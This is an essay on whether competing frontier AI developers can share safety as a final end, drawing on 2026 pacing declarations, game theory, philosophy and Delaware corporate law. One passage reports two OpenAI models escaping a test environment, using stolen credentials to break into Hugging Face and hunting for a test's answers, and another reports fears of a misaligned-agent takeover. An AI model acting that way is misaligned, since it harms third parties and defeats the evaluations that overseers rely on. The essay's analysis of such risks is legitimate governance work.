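# Whether competing AI developers can share safety goals as a common end

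## The rival developers and their public calls for a slower pace

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models that are among the most capable. They compete for customers, capital and staff, but most say they want advanced AI to arrive without a catastrophe. One question for AI governance and the philosophy of joint action is whether rivals can pursue that aim together for its own sake, or can cooperate only while it suits each of them. The question became practical in 2026, when the heads of several of these companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

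Five developers matter most here. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded in 2021 and runs, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an AI research arm, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company. Chinese developers are narrowing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

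Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion and has been profitable for two quarters in a row. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also heading for a stock offering, though the company says it will hold off this year while it continues its safety efforts. The rivals also do business with one another. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity.

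### Two meanings of "safety"

In this industry, "safety" can mean product quality. A safe model in this sense follows the customer's instructions, keeps their data private and does not embarrass the business that uses it. Customers pay for this kind of safety, so a developer that supplies more of it gains on its rivals.

"Safety" can also mean that no AI system causes catastrophic harm, and this is the goal at issue here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. One developer cannot achieve this goal for itself alone, because a company whose own products were harmless would still suffer from a rival's disaster along with everyone else.

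An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows how much the two meanings can differ. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one newly released and the other an internal research prototype, broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. No customer's request caused this, and a buyer comparing chatbots could not have predicted it.

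In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that people might judge AI's success the way they judge that of airlines, by whether flights are on time and don't crash. The two meanings of safety nearly coincide for airlines, because a crash mostly kills the airline's own customers, and customers avoid airlines that crash. A catastrophic AI failure, however, could hurt any number of people who aren't the developer's customers.

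Amodei's strategy for Anthropic combines the two meanings. He wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and that those employers then take more interest in the practice. This works for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about, but it is less clear whether it addresses dangers that no buyer notices.

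### The declarations of July to September 2026

Calls for restraint grew over the summer. Axios reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The call reflected a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next one faster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21.

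A week later, on July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. By August 2, the statement had 1,324 signers, according to Willison (2026).

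The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the broad support to this restraint, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the risks. The signatures therefore show support only for making a slowdown possible, which is a much smaller commitment than support for slowing down.

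OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. That argument rests on each party's self-interest, so it would appeal even to a developer that cared about nothing else.

In August OpenAI said that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on the company's website. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".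 He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until the industry had common safety bars, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in a thread on the company's forum, *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*), though he thought that broader interventions were still necessary.

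Meanwhile, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, resigned, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

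Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He argued that developers must make their models more capable at a slower rate, and gave two reasons. First, recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

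Pacing as Amodei defines it does not halt training. Companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, and they differ in who must act:

| Step | Content | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing, employee-like access, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models | Each company alone; Anthropic committed itself at once and called on governments to require the same of others |
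| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The whole industry, with government support for the legally difficult parts |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments, China's among them |

For the global step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

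The one measure that Anthropic took on alone was to work with embedded evaluators, which it had begun doing by November. Embedded evaluators make a slowdown verifiable, which is important if rivals are to trust one another, but they do not slow development themselves. The steps that would limit speed need other companies and governments. Amodei's stated reason was that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI.

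Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought that the details needed refining but called the "direction" correct, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that would not happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

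Sceptics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf objected that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would favour the leader, but this explains Amodei's call better than it explains Altman's agreement, since Karpf also describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic. Altman's reply raises a different doubt, about how much he conceded, because a company can withdraw outside scrutiny it has offered more easily than scrutiny required by law. Only days earlier, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

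### Why slowing down alone does not pay

The staff statement said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

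Two developers, A and B, can each be careful and spend the time that safety work needs, or rush. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, −4 | 1, 1 |

If two rival developers are both careful, they share the market and run little risk of catastrophe. If only one rushes, it takes customers and investors from the other, which still faces the danger its rival creates. If both rush, neither gains a lead and both face the risk.

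If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and −4 by being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

Trust does not solve the problem, because A does better by rushing even if it trusts B to be careful. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful then brings A an average of 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, while rushing brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Rushing is better by 5 − 4*p*, which is 5 if A is certain that B will rush and 1 if A is certain that B will be careful.

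The table also shows why the declarations of 2026 are weak evidence of a common purpose. A developer that cared only about its own payoff would rush but still sincerely want an arrangement that made everyone careful, because a payoff of 3 is better than 1. It would therefore sign a request for pacing tools and praise a rival's essay on pacing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries in the week of Coxon's resignation: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

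Real developers do not always behave as the table predicts. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The real payoffs may sometimes favor caution more than those in the table do. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's servers has selfish reasons to pause and investigate. Mowshowitz thinks that the labs underinvest in safety even judged by their own interests. Alternatively, some of the people making these decisions may care about more than their company's payoff.

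The dilemma therefore has two ways out. One is for someone to change the payoffs. According to the experts Nolan consulted, the developers want this from government, in the form of a neutral party that verifies a slowdown and holds every company to the same rules at the same time. The other is for the players to come to care about the result for all of them and choose accordingly.

It is unsettled whether the players are the companies, their leaders or their staff, so whether they can share the safety goal for its own sake has to be asked of each group. The companies endorsed the staff statement in their own names and have investors to satisfy. Among the leaders, Amodei wrote on his personal website and committed his company there. The staff signed alongside their competitors' employees and can leave, as Coxon did.

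## Having the same goal and sharing a goal

Parties share a goal for its own sake only if each cares about it apart from what it earns them, and they all want the same thing rather than different things described in the same words. AI developers could fail to meet either condition. A company might pursue safety only because it helps sell its products, or its leaders might care a great deal about safe AI but want it only if they are the ones who build it.

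### Final ends

A final end is something that a person values for its own sake and not only for what it brings. A train ticket has only instrumental value, because the traveller wants it just for the journey. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse the distinction between final and instrumental value with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The first is about how people value something, while the second is about where its goodness comes from. Something is intrinsically good if it has its goodness in itself, and extrinsically good if its goodness comes from another source.

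Value "in itself" and value "for its own sake" are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the two phrases for the same kind of value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend separating them with the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A collector may treasure the dress for its own sake, but its value comes from its connection with her, and an identical copy could not replace it. Some final ends therefore depend on a condition. In Korsgaard's example, the owner of a beautifully enamelled frying pan may love it partly for itself, but would not have wanted it if it were useless for cooking.

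Avoiding an AI catastrophe is valuable because of the people (and perhaps other creatures) a catastrophe would harm. If only intrinsically good things could be final ends, nobody could hold safety as a final end, and competing developers could not share it as one, by definition. The relevant distinction is between a developer that wants safety for those people's sake and one that wants it for revenue, reputation and recruits.

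A developer could also treat safety as Korsgaard's cook treats the pan, caring about it sincerely but only while the company stays solvent. That concern would fail under financial pressure, when rivals and the public would most need to rely on it.

### Two rulers who both wanted Milan

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) illustrates the other way to fail. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both claimed Milan and fought over it for years. In a joke that Kant repeats, Francis pledges that he wants whatever his brother Charles wants. The two rulers are at war because their wishes match word for word.

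Kant rejected the argument that because everyone desires happiness, that desire can serve as a moral law. He replied that each person wants their own happiness, so people's wills don't have a single object. Their aims may coincide by luck, but a rule can't be based on chance agreement.

Francis and Charles had parallel ends, which are goals that people describe in the same words but that each wants to achieve for himself. A shared end is one goal that several parties hold together, so that if any of them achieves it, all of them succeed. "Safe AI, built by us" is a parallel end, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both sign that statement and each would mean an outcome in which the other had lost. If they both signed "Safe AI, whoever builds it", they would mean the same outcome.

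The difference affects what developers have reason to do, even if they fear a catastrophe equally. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can be careful or rush. If it is careful, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if no catastrophe happens, it has a 50% chance of reaching safe advanced AI before its rival. If it rushes, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%, but if none happens, its chance of getting there first rises to 75%. It values its own success at 10 and a catastrophe at −10. Which option is better for it then depends on how much it values its rival's safe success.

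| The developer's goal | Worth of the rival's safe success | Average result if careful | Average result if it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, built by us | 0 | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| Safe AI, whoever builds it | 10 | 9.00 | 7.00 |

In the first row, being careful has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25, and rushing has an expected value of 0.85 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 4.88. The developer in that row therefore rushes, even though it dreads a catastrophe as much as the developer in the second row does. The second developer has no reason to rush, because it wouldn't gain anything it wants by overtaking its rival.

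A developer can also share a goal partially, by valuing its rival's success less than its own. With these numbers, caution becomes the better choice once the developer values the rival's success at more than about 2.4, or roughly a quarter of the value of its own. Hostility makes caution less attractive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for the point that enmity "can increase the danger of an AI-disaster".

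Mission statements cannot settle which kind of goal a developer has, since the same words fit both. Three questions get further:

1. Would the developer be content if a rival achieved the goal?
2. Would it keep the goal once the goal stopped paying?
3. What has it given up for the goal?

A developer could do well on one question and badly on another. Francis might have gone on wanting Milan after the wars had emptied his treasury, but he would not have been satisfied if Charles held it. Conversely, a company that sells chips to every AI developer is happy for any of them to avoid a disaster, but only because a disaster would hurt its sales.

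The question about sacrifice asks about what has already happened, so the answers are harder to fake. They can still mislead, because a company may give up revenue this year to earn more later, so each sacrifice by a developer needs to be examined separately. Philosophers also dispute whether a company can have ends, but the three questions apply equally to the people who run it and work for it. Staff can answer the question about a rival's success by moving to the rival, as Jacob Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

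### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI is unusual in having promised in writing to help a rival succeed. The promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that Willison dates to April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI "before we do", OpenAI promises "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

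Under the Charter, OpenAI also considers its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's stated goal is therefore very close to AI being safe, whoever builds it.

However, the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the two-year trigger is only an example. The mission counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others succeed, which doesn't quite mean that OpenAI would be content with a success it had no part in. In the same document, OpenAI insists that it must stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The better it does this, the less likely a rival is to come close to AGI first. In a near tie, OpenAI could argue that nobody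 had come close "before we do".

The promise is still in place, but its standing is weak. OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring proposal did not mention the Charter. In October 2025 the restructuring produced a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Delaware News (2025) reports that the state's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires it to publish the Charter as a description of those principles.

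The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original restructuring plan, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise. It added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The promise is also weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants because state officials had to ask for it. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

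*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out new principles for OpenAI without the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes further than the evidence, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August and the conditions set by the two states still applied. Altman also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but collaborating with a rival for a period is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete with it. He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, yet gave no reason for leaving out the promise to step aside.

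Nobody has ever tested OpenAI's promise. It requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival gets close to AGI, so a company that wanted AGI for itself could have made it just as easily. So far, the promise is almost no evidence that OpenAI has given anything up.

OpenAI's conduct towards its rivals is some indirect evidence of whether it would be content with their success. In late 2022 OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. The Information reports that OpenAI later asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back several competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

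Neither episode broke the promise, because no one was within two years of AGI by any agreed measure. But both rivals had made safety part of their stated purpose, so they were natural candidates for the help the Charter describes. OpenAI tried to beat one of them to market and to keep capital from both. A developer that counted a careful rival's success as its own would have had less reason to do either.

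Some critics have also made much of a change in how OpenAI describes its mission. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest tax filing as a non-profit dropped "safely" from the description, which now says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is weak evidence that the goal has changed, because the 2018 Charter states the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", and deals with safety separately.

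By September 2026, with Anthropic in front on Karpf's account, the situation the Charter describes had become much easier to imagine. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stood by the promise, and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. OpenAI could say which kinds of evidence would show a rival to be safety-conscious, who would estimate the chance of success, and what help it would offer. This would be a fair partial test of OpenAI's commitment, because a company that meant to keep the promise could give these details more easily than one that didn't.

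OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports, though the three companies continued to compete.

### Companies founded out of distrust

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop someone else from developing AGI first. Google already owned DeepMind, and in May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain's letter, the founders set up OpenAI as a non-profit because they believed the public would suffer if a company with proprietary profit motives developed AGI.

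Musk then came to doubt OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he wanted majority ownership, initial board control and the post of chief executive, and the others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. Musk left, saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. OpenAI wrote this account during a dispute with Musk, so it is hardly neutral, but both sides appeal to the same mission in the account.

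Anthropic began with a similar split, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world makes the transition through transformative AI safely, which is also neutral about who builds the AI.

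Distrust makes it hard to judge whether the founders were like Francis and Charles. Someone can want safe AI whoever builds it and still believe that a particular rival would build it unsafely. That person would be content if the rival succeeded, but doesn't expect it to, and so has an unselfish reason to compete. Someone who simply wants to win can use the same reasoning, which leads to the same action and sounds the same in public.

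One way to separate them is to check whether the distrust responds to evidence. A founder who competes only because a rival is careless should be able to say what would count as care, and should compete less hard if the rival provides it. The Charter partly does this with the phrase "value-aligned, safety-conscious", but OpenAI has never publicly named a rival that qualifies. A second way is to check whether the founders keep saying "someone careful" or start saying "us". TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic had told prospective investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch does not refute Anthropic's stated mission, since a company that wants influence over safety needs money, but Anthropic was offering investors a prize that, like Milan, only a few could hold.

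OpenAI's founders at first gave up the usual way of getting rich from a company, and Anthropic's founders left secure positions at the leading developer. These sacrifices, some of which later proved extremely lucrative, are evidence that the founders cared about more than money at the time. But they are poor evidence about whether the goal was shared, because people also make sacrifices to get something for themselves.

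Even if every founder sincerely wanted safe AI, no matter who built it, each new company added another competitor. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) traces the race towards ever more powerful models to the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. People who share an end may still race if they distrust one another, but good evidence of each party's conduct could end the race. Such evidence would not have helped Francis and Charles, because each wanted Milan for himself.

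### Can competitors share a final end?

Even if the developers came to trust one another, they would still compete for customers and staff. In section 79 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a reason to think that people trying to beat each other may still share a final end.

In what Rawls calls a "private society", people's ends compete or are independent, and they value common institutions only as a means to private aims. The society holds together because each member calculates that the arrangement benefits them. In a "social union", members share final ends and value their common activities for their own sake. Wanting the same thing is not enough to create a social union. Rawls gives an example close to Kant's, in which Grant and Lee both wanted to hold Richmond in the American Civil War, but this did not make them a community.

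Games are among Rawls's examples of social union. He separates the aim that the rules set, such as scoring the most runs, from the players' personal motives, such as exercise or excitement, and from any social purpose that the game serves. The players also have a shared end, which is a good play of the game. They achieve it only if they play fairly, the sides are roughly evenly matched and everyone feels that they are playing well. Both the winners and the losers can then take satisfaction in it. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of joint action, likewise allows that two chess players can play together while each tries to win.

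An AI developer can try to take all of its rival's customers and still share the safety goal with it. Winning customers would be its aim within the competition, and the arrival of advanced AI without catastrophe would be the shared end. But the shared end has to take priority over winning. A developer that shares the safety goal will not win a contract by skipping tests that the goal requires, just as a tennis player who wants a good match will not win it by making a false line call. Amodei's "race to the top" describes competition of this kind. So rivalry alone does not prove that the developers' ends are merely parallel.

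Waheed Hussain's *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020) is much more critical of rivalry. Hussain argues that some institutions make people compete for goods that matter greatly to their lives, such as good jobs or places in education, so that one person can secure the good only if another goes without. This gives people strong reasons to work against one another's vital interests, which fits badly with the concern that members of a community should have for each other. He does not object to friendly contests, but his objection to high-stakes competition applies even when it is fair and efficient.

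Hussain writes about citizens, and a company that loses market share is not owed the concern that a citizen is, but his point about structure still applies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident was a warning about a danger every developer faced. It was also bad publicity for OpenAI and so potentially good for its competitors' sales. People at a rival company could be sincerely alarmed and still have a commercial reason to welcome the news. Rawls's players are rarely in this position, because a player who wants a good game gains nothing he values if his opponent plays very badly.

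Tennis players need an opponent to have a good match, but developers don't need rivals to bring about safe AI. Competition may help by spreading good practices or hurt by shortening testing, but it is never part of what developers are trying to achieve. So the game analogy shows that rivals *can* share an end, but it gives no reason to expect that competing will lead them to.

The analogy also depends on features of games that AI development mostly lacks. Players accept the rules before they start, and an umpire often applies them. The developers had no common safety standard in September 2026, when Pachocki was still hoping for one. If a developer cuts a month of testing, its rivals may think it has cheated, but it can honestly believe it is playing fair because nobody had agreed how much testing was enough.

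The stakes of a game are also limited. Losing a tennis match changes little for the player, but a developer that falls behind may lose its investors and its best staff, and a catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to take part. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, Altman wrote that the prize, AGI, has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that no one has the ring. If that worked, it would lower the stakes and make the contest more like a game. But OpenAI plans to share the technology largely through its own products, so a competitor may wonder who will control it in the meantime.

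Finally, most games are followed by others, so a player who loses can recover, and one who cheats will have trouble finding opponents. AI development has been like this so far. OpenAI led in 2022, Anthropic had apparently overtaken it by 2026, and each new model starts another round. Recursive self-improvement might end this by giving one developer a lead that nobody could close. A developer that expects this, rightly or not, has less reason to protect its reputation for fair play and more reason to fear that its rivals will stop protecting theirs. The Charter's promise would take effect at about that point, when AGI was perhaps two years away and OpenAI would have little chance to recover what it gave up. A developer could be expected to keep such a promise only if it really would be content with its rival's success.

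## Whether a company can value safety for its own sake

Being content with a rival's success sounds like something only a person can manage. A sceptic can turn that thought into an argument that no company could hold safety as a final end, however well its staff mean:

1. Only agents have final ends, because valuing something for its own sake takes beliefs and aims.
2. A company is not an agent. It is a legal device that its owners use.
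3. The managers who run the device owe those owners returns.
4. So a company can pursue safety only as a means to returns.

If this argument is right, OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating only instrumentally when they endorsed the staff statement in July, and only individuals could share the safety goal. The first premise is hard to fault, but the second and third are weaker than they look.

### How a board can hold a view that most of its members reject

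In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit accept the first premise and deny the second. They define an agent as anything that represents how things are, has aims about how things should be, and acts to make things match those aims. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a company could meet it if its decisions followed consistently enough from its own beliefs and aims.

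List and Pettit argue that a company can have beliefs of its own, so "the board believes" is not just shorthand for "most directors believe". They use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors agree to release a model if, and only if, the testing was thorough and the safeguards work.

| | Was the testing thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
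| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board's majority views are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. By two votes to one, the board holds that the testing was thorough, that the safeguards work, and that the model should not be released, yet every director agreed that thorough testing and working safeguards were enough for release.

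The board can avoid this problem by voting only on the release, in which case it does not release the model. Or it can vote on the two conditions and let those results decide, in which case it releases a model that two of its three directors would have held back. If there were three conditions and each director doubted a different one, the board would use the second method to release a model that every director opposed.

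List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, count all members equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and still always produce complete and consistent answers. They conclude that to keep its decisions consistent, a group must settle some questions based on its other commitments, regardless of what most members think. The group's attitudes still depend on its members, but nobody can work them out by polling the members issue by issue.

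A safety policy can play the part in a company that a settled aim plays in a person's life. If a board has adopted a rule against releasing models with a certain ability, and it sticks to its rules, it will withhold such a model even when most directors would take the risk if they were deciding from scratch.

### The reply that group attitudes are useful fictions

One reply is that this is only a way of talking. People say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen because it helps them predict the next move, and "Anthropic values safety" might be a similar summary of what a few thousand employees do.

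Lars Moen strengthens the reply in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) by pointing out that members vote strategically. Director B sees that a vote on the two conditions will lead to release, so B also votes that the testing was inadequate. The first condition then fails, and the board holds the model back, as B wanted. The board's apparent view resulted from one director's strategic vote, so it can be explained by individuals alone.

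Moen shows that a voting procedure can't guarantee that a company will have attitudes that differ from its members'. Companies may still have such attitudes, since directors often can't predict one another's votes, and some would think it dishonest to misreport their own views.

OpenAI's history gives the sceptic stronger evidence. Its board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. Outside investigators later concluded that the directors had acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, and not because of worries about safety. But although the board had full legal authority to decide for OpenAI, it could not uphold its decision once enough people refused to work under it.

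Whether group attitudes are real or fictional makes little difference to the safety goal. If they are real, a company has safety as a final end when it keeps making decisions that promote safety even after doing so no longer helps it get anything else it wants. If they are fictional, the same pattern of decisions can still exist, but the credit for it goes to the people and rules that produce it. The sceptic therefore needs the third premise, that managers would have no right to produce such a pattern.

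### What managers owe the owners

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic case for that premise in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". He argued that executives are employees of the owners. An executive who does more for a social cause than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money, whether through lower returns for shareholders, higher prices for customers or lower wages for workers. In effect, the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it without having been elected to do either. On this view, a chief executive who delays a profitable model by six months for humanity's sake has taxed the shareholders. Friedman would not object to a delay that pays for itself by protecting the company's reputation, but he would call it self-interest.

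However, Friedman's argument is that managers should do what the owners want, which "generally will be" to make as much money as possible. He allowed that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then aim at the service and not at profit. So if the owners of an AI developer set it up to make AI safe, or bought into it knowing that this was its purpose, then by Friedman's reasoning its managers should pursue safety.

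The law for ordinary companies in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, is closer to the sceptic's premise. Judges there rarely second-guess directors who say that caution is good for the company in the long run. But in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that the directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist could not use the company's defences against a shareholder to protect a community mission at the expense of shareholder value. Directors also have little freedom to refuse a high bid. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duties.

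Directors of an ordinary company can therefore do a great deal for safety, provided they can defend it as a means to something else.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They can therefore spend money on safety without having to argue that shareholders will get it back. This defeats the sceptic's third premise as a general claim about companies.

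But balancing is a weak duty. Directors have no duty to put the mission first unless the charter adds one, as Not For Private Gain pointed out when OpenAI was planning its restructuring. Delaware law treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Given the same evidence about a model, one board could release it and another could shelve it, and both would probably be within the law.

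Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. People harmed by a model could bring other kinds of lawsuit, but not one demanding that directors weigh their interests properly. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Reuters expected Anthropic to be valued at about $1.5 trillion, in a story KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*, and 2% of that would be about $30 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made its public purpose far easier to enforce, at least on paper, and some of its own staff may well own enough shares to sue. But a suit still requires a shareholder who cares more about the purpose than about the share price.

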